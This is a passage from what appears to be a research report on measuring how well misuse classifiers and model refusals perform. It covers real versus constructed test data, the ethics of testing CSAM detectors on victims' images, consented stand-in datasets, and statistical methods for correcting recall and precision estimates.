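OpenAI also uses real conversations to test its models' own refusals. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 system card that recent models were nearly perfect on its standard set of prohibited requests, so the set could no longer show small improvements. It therefore introduced Production Benchmarks, a harder set based on real conversations. OpenAI runs this test with the filters switched off, so the scores don't measure how well the filters work.

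The conversations are real but far from typical. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* states that OpenAI built the set around cases its existing models handled poorly, and that error rates on it do not represent average traffic. This selection can also exaggerate progress, because a new model that makes as many mistakes as the old one, but on different conversations, will do better on a set of the old model's mistakes.

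In June 2026, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested how well such hard cases predict a model's behavior after release in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They compared hard prompts taken from real traffic with a method that takes ordinary past conversations, has a new model write the next reply, and counts how often it misbehaves. The comparison used 13 changes between releases in which the rate of some prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The hard prompts correctly predicted the direction of seven changes, about what chance would give, while the ordinary conversations correctly predicted 12.

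The comparison is small and concerns models, not filters, but it shows that real data can give poor predictions if testers select only the difficult cases. Sampling ordinary conversations instead can miss rare failures, since one that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

The table shows which results came from real messages and which from constructed ones.

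| Test | What it measured | Test material |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation, 2022 | Precision averaged over levels of recall | Real messages |
| ToxicChat, 2023 | Recall and precision | Real messages |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Extra refusals | Real conversations |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Share of attacks blocked | Constructed attacks on ten questions |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 | Flag rate | A month of real traffic |
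| Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts by paid attackers |
| OpenAI's filter for GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Ability to flag high-risk activity | Real and synthetic cases |
| Production Benchmarks, 2026 | The model's own safety, without filters | Difficult real conversations |

### WildChat and the people who volunteer

Outside researchers rarely have access to real traffic because, as OpenAI notes, user conversations are private and companies usually cannot share them. The main public alternative is *WildChat* (2024), a collection of more than a million conversations. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, gave users free access to chatbots running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed twice that researchers could collect and publish what they wrote. The Vicuna demonstration behind ToxicChat relied on a notice on its website that it collected conversations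 and might distribute them.

Companies already use WildChat to set thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues set two earlier filters to flag 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's own traffic, these filters flagged 0.073% and 0.038%. The WildChat rate was therefore roughly the right scale, but the two filters' rates in actual use differed almost twofold.

Williams and colleagues used WildChat in place of OpenAI's private conversations to predict how often a model would misbehave. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time. This makes it useful to outside researchers who have no better data, but its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and people now use chatbots for different tasks and with more tools.

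The volunteers were not typical users either. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that the service was free, needed no account and lacked ChatGPT's usual usage limits. It may therefore have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to test the model with explicit or prohibited requests. Heavy users also make up a larger share of WildChat than of a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot conversations. An excess of people testing explicit or prohibited requests could help explain why Anthropic's filters flagged a larger share of WildChat than of the company's own traffic.

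Somebody planning a serious crime would probably have avoided a service that promised to publish the conversation, although its anonymity might have reassured some. The notices did not make everyone cautious, however. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) reports that the conversations often contain private or identifying details.

Companies' own data can have a similar gap. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and temporary chats. A person who wanted to hide misuse could keep those conversations out of the sample by refusing that permission or using a temporary chat.

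## Does consent settle the ethics?

Consent alone does not make actors' footage the ethical choice. A researcher who films actors can show signed agreements, while a police force that tests a classifier on seized abuse images has none from the children in them. But the actors' agreements can cover less than they seem to, and testing on willing people does little for children whose abuse the classifier then misses.

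### The case against using victims' images

The offender made the image without the child's consent, which a child could not have given. A tester who uses it without asking the victim makes the abuse serve someone else's purpose again, even if that purpose is good.

Ballin, Humphries and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature on how police, courts, universities and companies use CSAM in *Survivor Perspectives on Institutional Use of Child Sexual Abuse Material*. They describe its continued circulation as psychologically harmful in itself, and say it can also lead strangers to harass survivors or publish their personal details. Survivors say that not knowing who has seen the pictures, or who might, keeps them anxious. One survivor, known as Amy, wrote in a victim impact statement, "I want it all erased. I want it all stopped."

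A copy of an abuse image on a police server does far less damage than one that offenders trade. But survivors can't easily find out who holds the images or why, so even careful research may add to their uncertainty. The test set could also leak, and nobody could reverse that. A sorted and labelled set would probably be more useful to offenders than the scattered files it came from.

Many victims cannot be asked for consent because police have never identified the children in the images. Some of those who have been identified are still children, and in some families a parent was the abuser. An adult survivor may not know that any pictures exist and would learn of them from the request for permission. Ballin and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Ost and Gillespie, who concluded that telling such people would probably do more harm than good. Ost and Gillespie based that conclusion on argument,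 without survivors taking part, and called for research on what victims think. Monash University's *Be heard* announces a survey that asks survivors how they would want to learn of such material.

Some victims could be asked for consent. In the United States, victims can opt in to notices when their images are part of the evidence in a conviction, so that they can claim compensation. Officials could ask the same people about research. They would reach only victims whom police have identified and who opted in, and other survivors might answer differently.

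### What survivors have said

Ballin and colleagues began their review because researchers were using more CSAM and it was unclear whether victims could consent. They found very little on what survivors think. The best source was a 2017 survey of 150 survivors by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which overrepresented Northern and Western Europe. Several survivors' groups, including a women's group called the Phoenix 11, have since advised researchers and policymakers. But the reviewers found no substantial research on what survivors know or think about the full range of ways organisations use the images.

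Victims' reported views conflict. A lawyer for abused children told journalists that several clients would have welcomed police using their images to track down abusers, and that consulting victims would give them back some control. But Amy wanted every copy gone. Ballin and colleagues suggest that regaining a say over the images may help some survivors recover, but that others would find further contact with the authorities about the images painful.

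None of this is direct evidence about testing classifiers. Amy was writing about strangers seeing and recognising the pictures, and the lawyer was talking about catching offenders. Two of the five reviewers, Lewis and Rolan, helped design a project that collects consented photographs to reduce the need for CSAM in research, so they had already taken a position on using CSAM this way. Still, the review's finding that institutions rarely consult survivors is hard to dispute when so few studies exist.

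The same research group later interviewed and surveyed survivors. Monash University's *Handle with care* (2025) reports that the study calls for reforms to how institutions handle CSAM, centred on survivors' voices, rights and safety.

Ballin and colleagues distinguish between telling survivors how organisations might use images of abuse and telling a particular person how their own images will be used. A police force could publish the general information without revealing to anyone that images of them exist. It could then let survivors who come forward ask it to leave their images out of tests. This would give some control to those who want it, but it would fall short of consent. People who never saw the notice would have agreed to nothing, and a survivors' group could not agree on their behalf.

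### The case for testing on real abuse

A classifier that misses abuse also harms victims, because the images stay online and police may not learn that a child is in danger. Good results on stand-ins can hide this problem. For example, two networks ranked one way on a lawful test and the opposite way on the Polish hotline's images. A company that relies on stand-ins may stop looking for a better tool.

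Supporters of real testing are only partly right when they say that it serves the victims whose images it uses. Police already hold every image in such a test set, and platforms can find copies of known images by matching hashes, so a better classifier mainly helps children whose abuse nobody has catalogued. It may also help a child in the test set if other pictures of that child surface later. Real testing therefore burdens one victim mainly to help others, which is normally a reason to seek consent.

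The argument can still succeed only if the real material adds information that stand-ins cannot provide and that could change what somebody does. If a platform would install the same classifier at the same threshold whatever the result, the test uses victims' images without any benefit. The case is much stronger if a hotline will use the score to choose between two products, or a platform will use it to decide whether to block uploads without human review.

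The number of images matters too. A measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points with 400 abusive images and about 0.4 points with 40,000. Few decisions depend on the extra precision, so it would rarely justify using another 39,600 images. A tester who wants separate results for boys, for infants or for pictures without faces would need more than 400, but would have a specific reason for using them.

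Some people who have worked to avoid using real material accept that testing may require it. Rolan and Lewis (2024), in *The perpetual twilight of records*, argue that technology meant to prevent the exploitation of children should not depend on exploitative data. They want to develop classifiers without CSAM, but think police will very likely still need real material to test and certify them. Ballin and colleagues point out that policymakers often rely on companies' claims about how well their tools work, but outsiders generally don't verify those claims.

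Medical research offers a partial precedent. In many countries, ethics committees can waive consent for studies of existing patient records if asking for it is impracticable and the risk to patients is low. Asking survivors for consent to use CSAM is often impracticable too, but the risk to them is harder to call low because researchers know so little about how they would react.

### Does custodial testing meet the objection?

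Custodial testing is usually what Ballin and colleagues call "hands off" and "eyes off", meaning the images stay in police custody and nobody outside the investigation looks at them. This largely answers concerns about copying and makes a leak less likely. Testing also carries less risk than training, because nobody can reconstruct a picture from a recall figure.

Testing on real images sometimes requires people to view them again. Investigators have often already classified the images, so a simple test of recall may need no new labels. But Coelho and colleagues' test of room recognition required a police agent to view images again and label them. Outsiders are normally not allowed to see the images, but there have been exceptions. Interpol once gave a researcher from the children's charity ECPAT supervised access to images of unidentified victims in its database.

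Custody also doesn't give survivors any say. Ballin and colleagues quote a warning from 2005 that knowing about images in a police database "may be just as harmful for the child". Survivors also have some reason to doubt that police keep the images out of sight, because a Queensland police unit in Australia showed seized images to offenders to maintain its undercover officers' false identities.

Whether custodial testing is acceptable depends on why using the images is wrong. If it is wrong because it exposes survivors to further harm, a small test that informs an important decision is justified, since good custody removes most of that harm, though not the distress of knowing that the images are in use. Better security makes no difference if the wrong is using someone's abuse without their permission. Someone who holds that view would have to decide whether the interests of children still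 being abused can outweigh the wrong.

Sole custody of a test set makes it easier to respect a survivor's refusal or withdrawal of consent. A police force that holds the only copy can remove the survivor's images on request and run the classifiers again, but the publisher of a downloadable dataset cannot remove them from copies that people have already downloaded.

### Childhood photographs given by adults

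Researchers who build CSAM detectors also need ordinary pictures of children to train the detectors and check for false alarms. Rolan and Lewis say that meaningful consent to such uses should be free from coercion, given before the use, informed, specific to a purpose and open to withdrawal. They also compared how consent was obtained for existing collections of children's pictures, and the table gives some examples alongside their own project.

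| Collection | Source of the pictures | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile 80K | The open web | Nobody |
| COFID | Australian passport records | Parents, as a condition of applying for a passport |
| Yoti's age-estimation set | App users, parents' contributions and purchased pictures | Users over 13 who had not opted out; parents, for the pictures they contributed |
| CAFE | Children photographed for the set | Parents, for this specific purpose |
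| My Pictures Matter | Adults' own childhood photographs | The person in the picture, now an adult |

A project could describe any of these collections except Juvenile 80K as consented. But a parent who needs a passport for a child can't freely refuse the terms.

My Pictures Matter, a campaign by Monash University and the Australian Federal Police, does not need parental consent because its contributors are adults. It stores each contributor's email address separately from the pictures, and contributors can change their permissions or withdraw. One contributor later found that they did not have permission from another person in a photograph. The researchers deleted that photograph and kept the contributor's other pictures.

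This standard of consent has kept the project from collecting most of the pictures it hoped for. At the launch in June 2022, Monash University aimed to collect at least 100,000 images by the end of the year. The Australian Federal Police's *AFP launches call to action to help combat child sexual abuse*, published in September 2023, reported fewer than 1,000, although the first phase alone needed 10,000. The project does not appear to have published a later count, or results for a classifier trained on the pictures.

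The size of the collection limits what testers can learn from it. If a detector flagged none of 1,000 harmless childhood photographs, its true false positive rate could still be almost 0.4%. A platform that checks a million harmless pictures of children a day could then get up to 3,800 false alarms daily. If the detector flagged none of 100,000 photographs, the upper limit would be about 38 a day.

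A set of 1,000 pictures would not cover children evenly either. Spread across ages 0 to 17, it comes to about 55 pictures for each year of age. If 3% showed children from a particular ethnic group, that group would have fewer than two pictures per year of age. The contributors are also volunteers who have internet access and are willing to give photographs to a project involving the police. Rolan and Lewis plan to look for underrepresented groups and appeal to them directly.

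Asking adults for their childhood photographs also biases the test set. Contributors must be at least 18, so any photograph of an eight-year-old was taken at least ten years ago, and many are probably scans of prints. A detector that does well on them might do worse on pictures from a current phone. The project also rejects nudity, and its researchers have deleted pictures of naked children that people sent in innocently. This rule is sensible, but it excludes innocent bath and beach photographs, which are among the images a CSAM classifier is most likely to flag by mistake.

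Distrust of the police may be one reason for the shortage. iTnews' *AFP, Monash Uni crowdsource images to train AI to detect child abuse* reported that the Australian Federal Police had earlier tried Clearview AI, a facial recognition service built on pictures scraped from the internet. Australia's privacy regulator found that the force had breached its privacy obligations by using the service. My Pictures Matter does not permit facial recognition, and Monash University owns the collection, but some of the project's researchers may also be police employees.

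Rolan and Lewis note that informed consent requires people to stop and read, while online campaigns spread when people pass them on without much thought. Some survivors of child sexual abuse wrote to ask whether they could send ordinary photographs from the period of the abuse. The researchers said yes and took the question as a sign of trust.

Withdrawal has limits here too. Rolan and Lewis plan to issue fixed editions of the collection, because researchers need a stable dataset to repeat each other's results. They have to balance this against removing withdrawn pictures promptly. Deleting a picture also doesn't undo what a trained model has already learned from it.

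### What paid actors agreed to

According to Dolhansky and colleagues, the performers in the Deepfake Detection Challenge consented to Facebook filming them, including them in a machine-learning dataset and altering their faces with machine-learning models. Critics had objected to earlier datasets that used people's faces without permission, and Facebook responded by releasing a small preview dataset with consenting actors.

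Even this agreement's scope is unclear. Facebook also replaced the voices in some clips, but the paper's description of what the actors agreed to mentions only faces. Meta describes an agreement to the "use and manipulation of their likenesses", which could include voices. Facebook collected more than 38 days of footage, although most of the actors never appeared in the finished clips. My Pictures Matter, by contrast, tries to collect only what its immediate research needs.

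Meta's description of the dataset doesn't mention a right to withdraw, and such a right would be hard to honour. The company released the clips so that researchers could keep using them after the competition. Downloading them requires an Amazon cloud account, which might help Meta trace who has a copy, but the company can't delete copies on other people's machines.

Later uses can also differ from what the actors had in mind. Miyachi and Uys tested a commercial detector on the clips in 2026, which is close to the original purpose. But the dataset contains genuine footage of hundreds of people along with altered versions, and someone could use it to build a better face-swap program. An actor who signed up in 2019 to help catch deepfakes may not have wanted that.

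#### When a licence is not permission

The competition also exposed a gap between copyright and consent. Members of the team All Faces Are Real said in 2020 that the organisers had disqualified their first-place entry over extra training data from YouTube. The videos had open licences, but the team said it could not produce written permission from the people in them. Meta's results list the team seventh and do not mention a disqualification, so this account relies on the team's word.

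An open licence normally comes from the copyright owner, often the person who made the video, and not from everyone in it. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* notes that many dataset developers wrongly assume that Creative Commons licences, a common type, resolve privacy concerns. It also reports that the few consent-based datasets for checking fairness, with labels supplied by the people shown, have little geographical diversity.

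If the team's account is right, the organisers were stricter about entrants' training data than about their own hidden test, since the actors' agreements did not cover the people in the internet videos in that test. Facebook could reasonably respond that it kept the test videos private and used them only to measure performance. The same defence supports custodial testing, and it depends on limited use and good security rather than consent.

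### Synthetic examples and the people behind them

Machine-generated pictures raise a consent problem even though nobody poses for them, because image generators learn from pictures of real people, most of whom never agreed to it. Some of those people may have been abuse victims, because the LAION-5B training dataset contained links to CSAM.

That dataset also linked to ordinary pictures of children. Information Age's *Photos of Australian kids used to train AI without consent* reports that Human Rights Watch checked 5,850 of the dataset's 5.85 billion links and found 190 identifiable photographs of Australian children, some with the child's name in the caption. The sample was probably not random, because the same share of the whole dataset would be 190 million pictures of Australian children. Nobody had asked the children in the photographs whether a company could train an image generator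 on their pictures.

A tester who generates harmless pictures with such a model uses what the model learned from those children only indirectly. The connection is much closer if the tester adapts the model to a particular person. Creţu and colleagues did this with a celebrity child, to check whether a generator trained without pictures of children could still learn to depict one. They took the images from the child's public social media profiles, as is common in their field, and believed at the time that publication showed the child had agreed to the photographs being public. Such agreement is different from agreeing to an experiment on copying one's face. They now write that they would ideally have asked both child and parent, and would probably have chosen a family that was not famous.

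Realistic synthetic abuse imagery can also do harm after it is made. The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 and found that such material is now often hard to tell from real abuse imagery, according to the Youth Justice Legal Centre's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026). If a test set of such imagery leaked, offenders could trade it, and police might spend time searching for a child who doesn't exist. Ballin and colleagues add that when someone generates new pictures to extend an existing series, the legal distinction between real and synthetic may mean nothing to a survivor.

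Test data with harmless content can also be risky to publish. Creţu and colleagues labelled web images by hand according to whether they showed children, but did not publish the set because offenders could have used it to test their own tools for finding pictures of children. That risk would have remained even if everyone shown had consented.

### Strain on people who label or perform abuse

Real material also affects the people who have to look at it. Ballin and colleagues cite extensive research on trauma among police officers who view CSAM, as well as studies of prosecutors and counsellors. Police forces usually offer formal support, although how well it works is debatable. Content moderators at online platforms may get very little.

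This strain is also a reason to want better classifiers. The Australian Federal Police received more than 40,000 reports of online child exploitation in the financial year before its 2023 appeal, and each report can contain large numbers of images and videos. A classifier that sorts this material well reduces how much of it officers have to view. The fairest approach for testers is to reuse labels from past investigations and ask officers to look again only where a labeling error could change the result.

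Research on people who perform abuse for datasets is much harder to find. The actors in the Deepfake Detection Challenge mostly talked to a camera for about 15 minutes, which is unlikely to have distressed many of them. Role-played bullying carries more risk. A pupil cast as the victim receives insults from classmates, some of whom may know what will hurt, and they all go back to the same school afterwards. A researcher who assigns roles at random could give the victim's role to a child who is already being bullied.

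Parents' permission does not remove these risks. Organisers can let pupils stop at any time, talk with them afterwards, and use invented characters, as the Belgian experiment did. They could also measure distress before and after the session, which would begin to fill the gap in the evidence.

Machine-written conversations spare performers from acting out abuse, but somebody still has to check the output. The more realistic and severe the generated abuse is, the more labelling it resembles reading real abuse.

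## How can stand-ins be combined with a little real data?

A tester can use a small amount of real data to correct a score obtained on stand-ins, or at least to see how far off it is. Which method the tester can use depends mostly on what real data is available.

| Method | Real data needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Figures on how common each kind of case is | The classifier does equally well on staged and real examples of the same kind |
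| Anchor set | A hundred or more labelled real items, which can stay in custody | The items resemble the abuse the classifier will face |
| Comparing several classifiers | Each classifier's score on real items | A new classifier follows the same pattern as those already tested |
| Sampling live traffic | The platform's own traffic | The labels are almost always right |
| Prediction-powered inference | A small labelled sample and a large unlabelled one | Both samples come from the same population |

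### Reweighting the mix of cases

Take an invented detector of abuse images that catches 95% of images with a visible face and 60% of those without one. In a test set of 2,000 stand-ins, 1,800 show a face, so the measured recall is:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

If only half of the real abuse images show a face, the expected recall is much lower:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

In general, the tester measures recall separately for each kind of case, then averages the results using each kind's share of real abuse:

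estimated recall = Σ (share of case k in real abuse × recall on stand-ins of case k)

Shares can come from a hotline's statistics or a police force's records, so the tester never needs to hold an image. But the estimate has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 1.2 for the original score, because half of the estimate depends on only 200 stand-ins.

Reweighting corrects the mix of categories, but not differences between staged and real pictures within a category. If the staged pictures without faces are well lit and the real ones are dark, the detector might catch only 45% of the real ones. True recall would then be 70%, not the 77.5% estimated by reweighting. The tester could add lighting as another category, but each added category leaves fewer stand-ins in each group. Reweighting also can't account for a kind of abuse that is missing from the stand-ins.

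The shares can be wrong too, since records usually cover only abuse that somebody found. If the records covered only images this detector had flagged, 61% of them would show a face. Reweighting to that share would give a recall estimate of 81%, which is still too high.

### Anchor sets

An anchor set is a small sample of real material that testers use to check or correct scores obtained on stand-ins. Suppose police run the invented detector on 150 real abuse images and it flags 111, a recall of 74%. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of:

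74% ± 1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 150) = roughly 67% to 81%

The score of about 92% on stand-ins is far outside this interval, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The gap is 17.5 points, with a margin of error of 7.1 points, so testing on stand-ins overstates recall on this kind of material by about 10 to 25 points. The reweighted estimate of 77.5% is inside the interval, so it is consistent with the results on real images, though this does not prove that the reweighting was right.

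Making more stand-ins would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 150 real images. Using 200,000 stand-ins instead of 2,000 would reduce the margin of error on the gap only from 7.1 points to 7.0. The tester would need about 600 real images to halve the margin of error.

The approximation behind that interval is unreliable in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred items and recommends Bayesian intervals or conventional ones better suited to small samples. The choice makes little difference for the full anchor set, where a Wilson interval runs from 66% to 80%, but it matters more for subgroups. If the anchor set had ten pictures of infants and the detector caught all ten, the usual approximation would give an interval of 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 72% to 100%.

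#### Fixing the threshold before the test

The tester should choose the detector's threshold before the anchor test, as an operator would have to. *Reality Check* (Schäfer and Steinebach, 2026) tested fake-speech detectors on laboratory clips and on clips from social media. For the detector AASIST, the threshold that balanced the two kinds of error was 5.61 on the laboratory clips and 1.94 on a set of celebrity clips. The paper also tested three detectors on full-length recordings, mostly from Instagram, with the threshold set at a probability of 50%. All three classified every recording as genuine.

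If the tester instead picks the best threshold after seeing the real items, the result measures what the detector could achieve with information its operator will not have.

#### Reusing the same anchor set

An anchor set loses value each time developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose a company submits ten versions that all have a true recall of 74% and make unrelated mistakes. On 150 images, the best of the ten would score about 79% or 80% on average, by luck. The custodian can limit submissions, or reserve part of the set for a final test that each company may take only once.

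The custodian can also make later tests comparable by storing a fixed split with the dataset. The Brazilian police now do this with Ernesto and colleagues' split, so another team can train and test on the same parts.

The interval accounts only for chance variation, not for any bias in the sample towards abuse that had already been detected. The tester should therefore ask how the custodian selected the items and report the answer with the result.

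### Do classifiers keep their order?

A buyer may care less about a classifier's exact recall than about which of several products is best. If a custodian can test a few of them on real material, the tester can compare their ranking there with their ranking on the stand-ins. If the rankings agree, the tester can fit a line to the two sets of scores and use it to predict another classifier's score on real material from its score on stand-ins.

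Research on image recognition gives some reason for optimism. For *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), the researchers trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on ordinary test sets and on sets from a different source. Accuracy usually fell on the second set, but the models largely kept their order. The relationship was close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

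Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on ordinary data)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and a and b are constants estimated from the models already tested. The line explained 98% of the variation between models for satellite pictures from later years. For wildlife photographs from new cameras, it explained 88% among models that were first trained on a large general collection and 54% among those trained from scratch.

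The relationship did not hold for pictures of tissue samples. Among models that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy on samples from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

#### When the better score belongs to the worse model

Teney, Oh and colleagues later found cases where the order reverses, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). They used the same tissue pictures and retrained the last layer of each model for one to ten passes through the data. Longer training tended to raise accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lower it on the new one. They also found some reversal in four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed these cases by comparing too narrow a range of models, for example by looking at each model only at the end of training.

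The usual explanation is that models rely on cues that help on one set and mislead on the other. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, show that the straight line disappears when moving from one set to the other changes these cues enough to hurt the models that rely on them. Most of the popular test sets they examined contain no such change, which may be why the line looked dependable. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the line disappear.

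A change from stand-ins to real abuse is likely to be the harmful kind, because artefacts of how the stand-ins were produced may not appear in real material. The classifier that best uses those artefacts would rank first on the stand-ins and could rank last on real material.

An overall trend can also hide subgroups in which it reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which the more accurate models did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. A tester who finds that the rankings agree overall should still check important subgroups separately, such as messages in a minority language.

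Differences in training data also make this research harder to apply to misuse classifiers. Miller and colleagues trained most of their models on data from the same source as the ordinary test set, whereas commercial misuse classifiers come from companies with different training data, some of it real abuse. A classifier trained on real abuse might score lower than its rivals on stand-ins but higher on real abuse, so a single line relating the two scores would not fit all the classifiers.

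#### Five fake-speech detectors

Schäfer and Steinebach's results allow a direct check. They used five detectors, all trained on the ASVspoof 5 laboratory collection. In-the-Wild is the set of celebrity clips, and SocialDF is the set of recordings mostly from Instagram. The table gives equal error rates, so lower is better.

| Detector | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | SocialDF, whole recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
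| Nes2Net | 5.9% | 13.7% | 42.9% |
| AASIST with Wav2Vec2 | 7.4% | 10.6% | 38.1% |
| AASIST | 25.3% | 26.1% | 38.9% |
| Whisper-based | 25.9% | 22.9% | 50.6% |
| RawNet3 | 38.8% | 62.1% | 49.8% |

The laboratory ranking predicts the ranking on In-the-Wild well. The same two detectors lead, and only detectors with adjacent ranks swap places. The laboratory ranking is much less useful for SocialDF. Adding Wav2Vec2, a speech model trained on a large amount of audio, cut AASIST's error rate by 18 points in the laboratory but by less than one point on SocialDF. A company that bought the larger detector because of the laboratory result might gain almost nothing.

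Predicting the detectors' error rates is harder than predicting their order. When a line like Miller and colleagues' is fitted to four of the detectors and used to predict the fifth's error rate on In-the-Wild, the prediction is off by between 2 and 31 percentage points, depending on which detector is left out. RawNet3's predicted error rate is 31%, half its actual rate of 62%.

This leave-one-out check requires no further testing once the scores exist, and testers should report its result alongside any prediction. They should also compare classifiers at the same false positive rate, or with AUC. Otherwise a classifier with a low threshold will have high recall on both sets and make the relationship look stronger than it is. Even a good fit may not identify the best product. For example, the five winners of the Deepfake Detection Challenge ranked differently on the public and hidden sets.

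#### Predictions without labels

One method needs real items but no labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when neural networks' accuracy on one dataset plots as a straight line against their accuracy on another, the rate at which two networks give the same answer does too. A tester can measure that agreement on unlabelled items and use it to estimate accuracy. This could spare police officers from labelling images again.

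Methods for predicting a classifier's performance on new data work least well where testers of misuse classifiers most need them. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they failed on datasets with strong misleading cues. Two classifiers that rely on the same artefact can agree and both be wrong.

### Sampling live traffic

A platform can estimate recall on its own traffic if it checks some of the items that its classifier did not flag. Suppose an invented platform receives 1,000,000 items in a week. Its classifier flags 1,000, and moderators confirm that 800 of these are abusive. They then label a random 5,000 of the other 999,000 items and find two that are abusive. The estimated number of missed items is:

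2 / 5,000 × 999,000 ≈ 400

Estimated recall is therefore 800 / (800 + 400), or about 67%.

This method needs no stand-ins and no assumption about how they resemble real abuse, but its estimate depends on only two items. Finding two missed items in a sample of 5,000 is compatible with about 50 to 1,440 missed items in the whole stream, so recall could be anywhere from 36% to 94%.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) calculates that a platform would need about 9,500 labels to estimate the share of missed abuse to within 20% of its true value if one unflagged item in 100 is abusive, and about 96,000 if one in 1,000 is. By the same formula, the invented platform would need about 240,000 labels, and would then know its recall to within about five percentage points.

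Wei and colleagues are interested in the cost partly for legal reasons. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but does not define the word. They argue that platforms should report precision and recall. In their example, a filter based on ten keywords was nearly 95% accurate on a large collection of news comments but caught only a third of the toxic ones.

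#### Sampling by score band

Unflagged items that scored just below the threshold are more likely to be abusive than those that scored near zero. A tester can divide the unflagged items into score bands, label a random sample from each, and combine the results:

share of missed abuse = Σ (share of unflagged items in band h × share of band h's sample that is abusive)

This is the same weighted average as in reweighting, but here the items in each band are real and randomly chosen, so the estimate is unbiased. Wei and colleagues note that this holds even if the scores are poor, though the method then saves less work. They recommend bands with equal numbers of items and a small pilot sample from each, to show where further labels would be most useful. In a trial on six Reddit forums, this reduced the labels needed by 15% to 42%.

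The trial also gave moderation recall for personal attacks, which ranged from 10% on the politics forum to 84% on the legal advice forum. These are upper limits because Wei and colleagues could not see the removed comments and assumed that all of them contained personal attacks. The figures also include removals by human moderators.

Score bands help less when a classifier gives some abuse a very low score. Suppose the invented platform again labels 5,000 unflagged items. This time it takes 1,000 from the 9,000 items that scored just below the threshold and finds 30 abusive ones, which implies 270 missed items in that band. It takes the other 4,000 from the remaining 990,000 and finds none.

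The 30 items make a recall above about 81% unlikely. But finding no abuse in 4,000 low-scoring items is still consistent with about 900 abusive items in that band, which would put recall at only about 40%. Banding has greatly improved the upper limit on recall but barely changed the lower one. Stand-ins can show a tester which kinds of abuse score near zero, so the tester can search the traffic for similar items. Those searches would find examples of missed abuse but would not measure how common it is.

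#### Weighted sampling and machine labels

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses a continuous version of score bands. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score. The estimate corrects for this, so an item with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

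Favouring high-scoring items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, moderate weighting by score made the interval 46% narrower, but very strong weighting made it nearly three times as wide as moderate weighting did. If an item with a one-in-100,000 chance of selection is selected and turns out to be abusive, it counts as 100,000 abusive items and can dominate the estimate.

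Pinterest's system measures how many views went to violating content, not its classifiers' recall. A platform could adapt the method to estimate recall by sampling unflagged items, but it would have to decide whether to count items or views, because a classifier that misses one widely seen video may have high recall by item but low recall by view.

Pinterest uses language models to label more than a million sampled items a day. When abuse is rare, a labeller's false positives can outnumber the real cases, just as a classifier's can. If the labeller wrongly marked one harmless item in 1,000 as abuse, it would add about five false cases to the two real ones in the invented platform's random sample. The platform would then estimate that it had missed 1,400 items, and its apparent recall would fall from 67% to 36%.

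Moderators can prevent most of this by checking every item that the model marks as abusive, which takes little time when there are few of them. Alternatively, they can measure the labeller's recall and false positive rate on a random sample and correct the result:

true share = (measured share − labeller's false positive rate) / (labeller's recall − labeller's false positive rate)

This correction becomes unstable when the measured share is close to the false positive rate, because a tiny error in either can double the answer or reduce it to zero.

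### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a general method for combining a few trusted labels with many cheap predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average of the predictions, then subtract the average error found on the items that also have trusted labels:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) − yᵢ]

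Here the x̃ᵢ are N items without trusted labels, the xᵢ are n items with trusted labels, f is the prediction for an item, and y is its trusted label. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the correction the rectifier.

Suppose an invented platform wants to know its precision on 20,000 flagged messages. A language model labels all of them and calls 70% abusive. Experts label a random 400. The model called 71% of these abusive and the experts 63%, so the model's figure is about 8 points too high, and the corrected precision is 62%. The margin of error is:

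1.96 × √(σ²(f − y) / n + σ²(f) / N)

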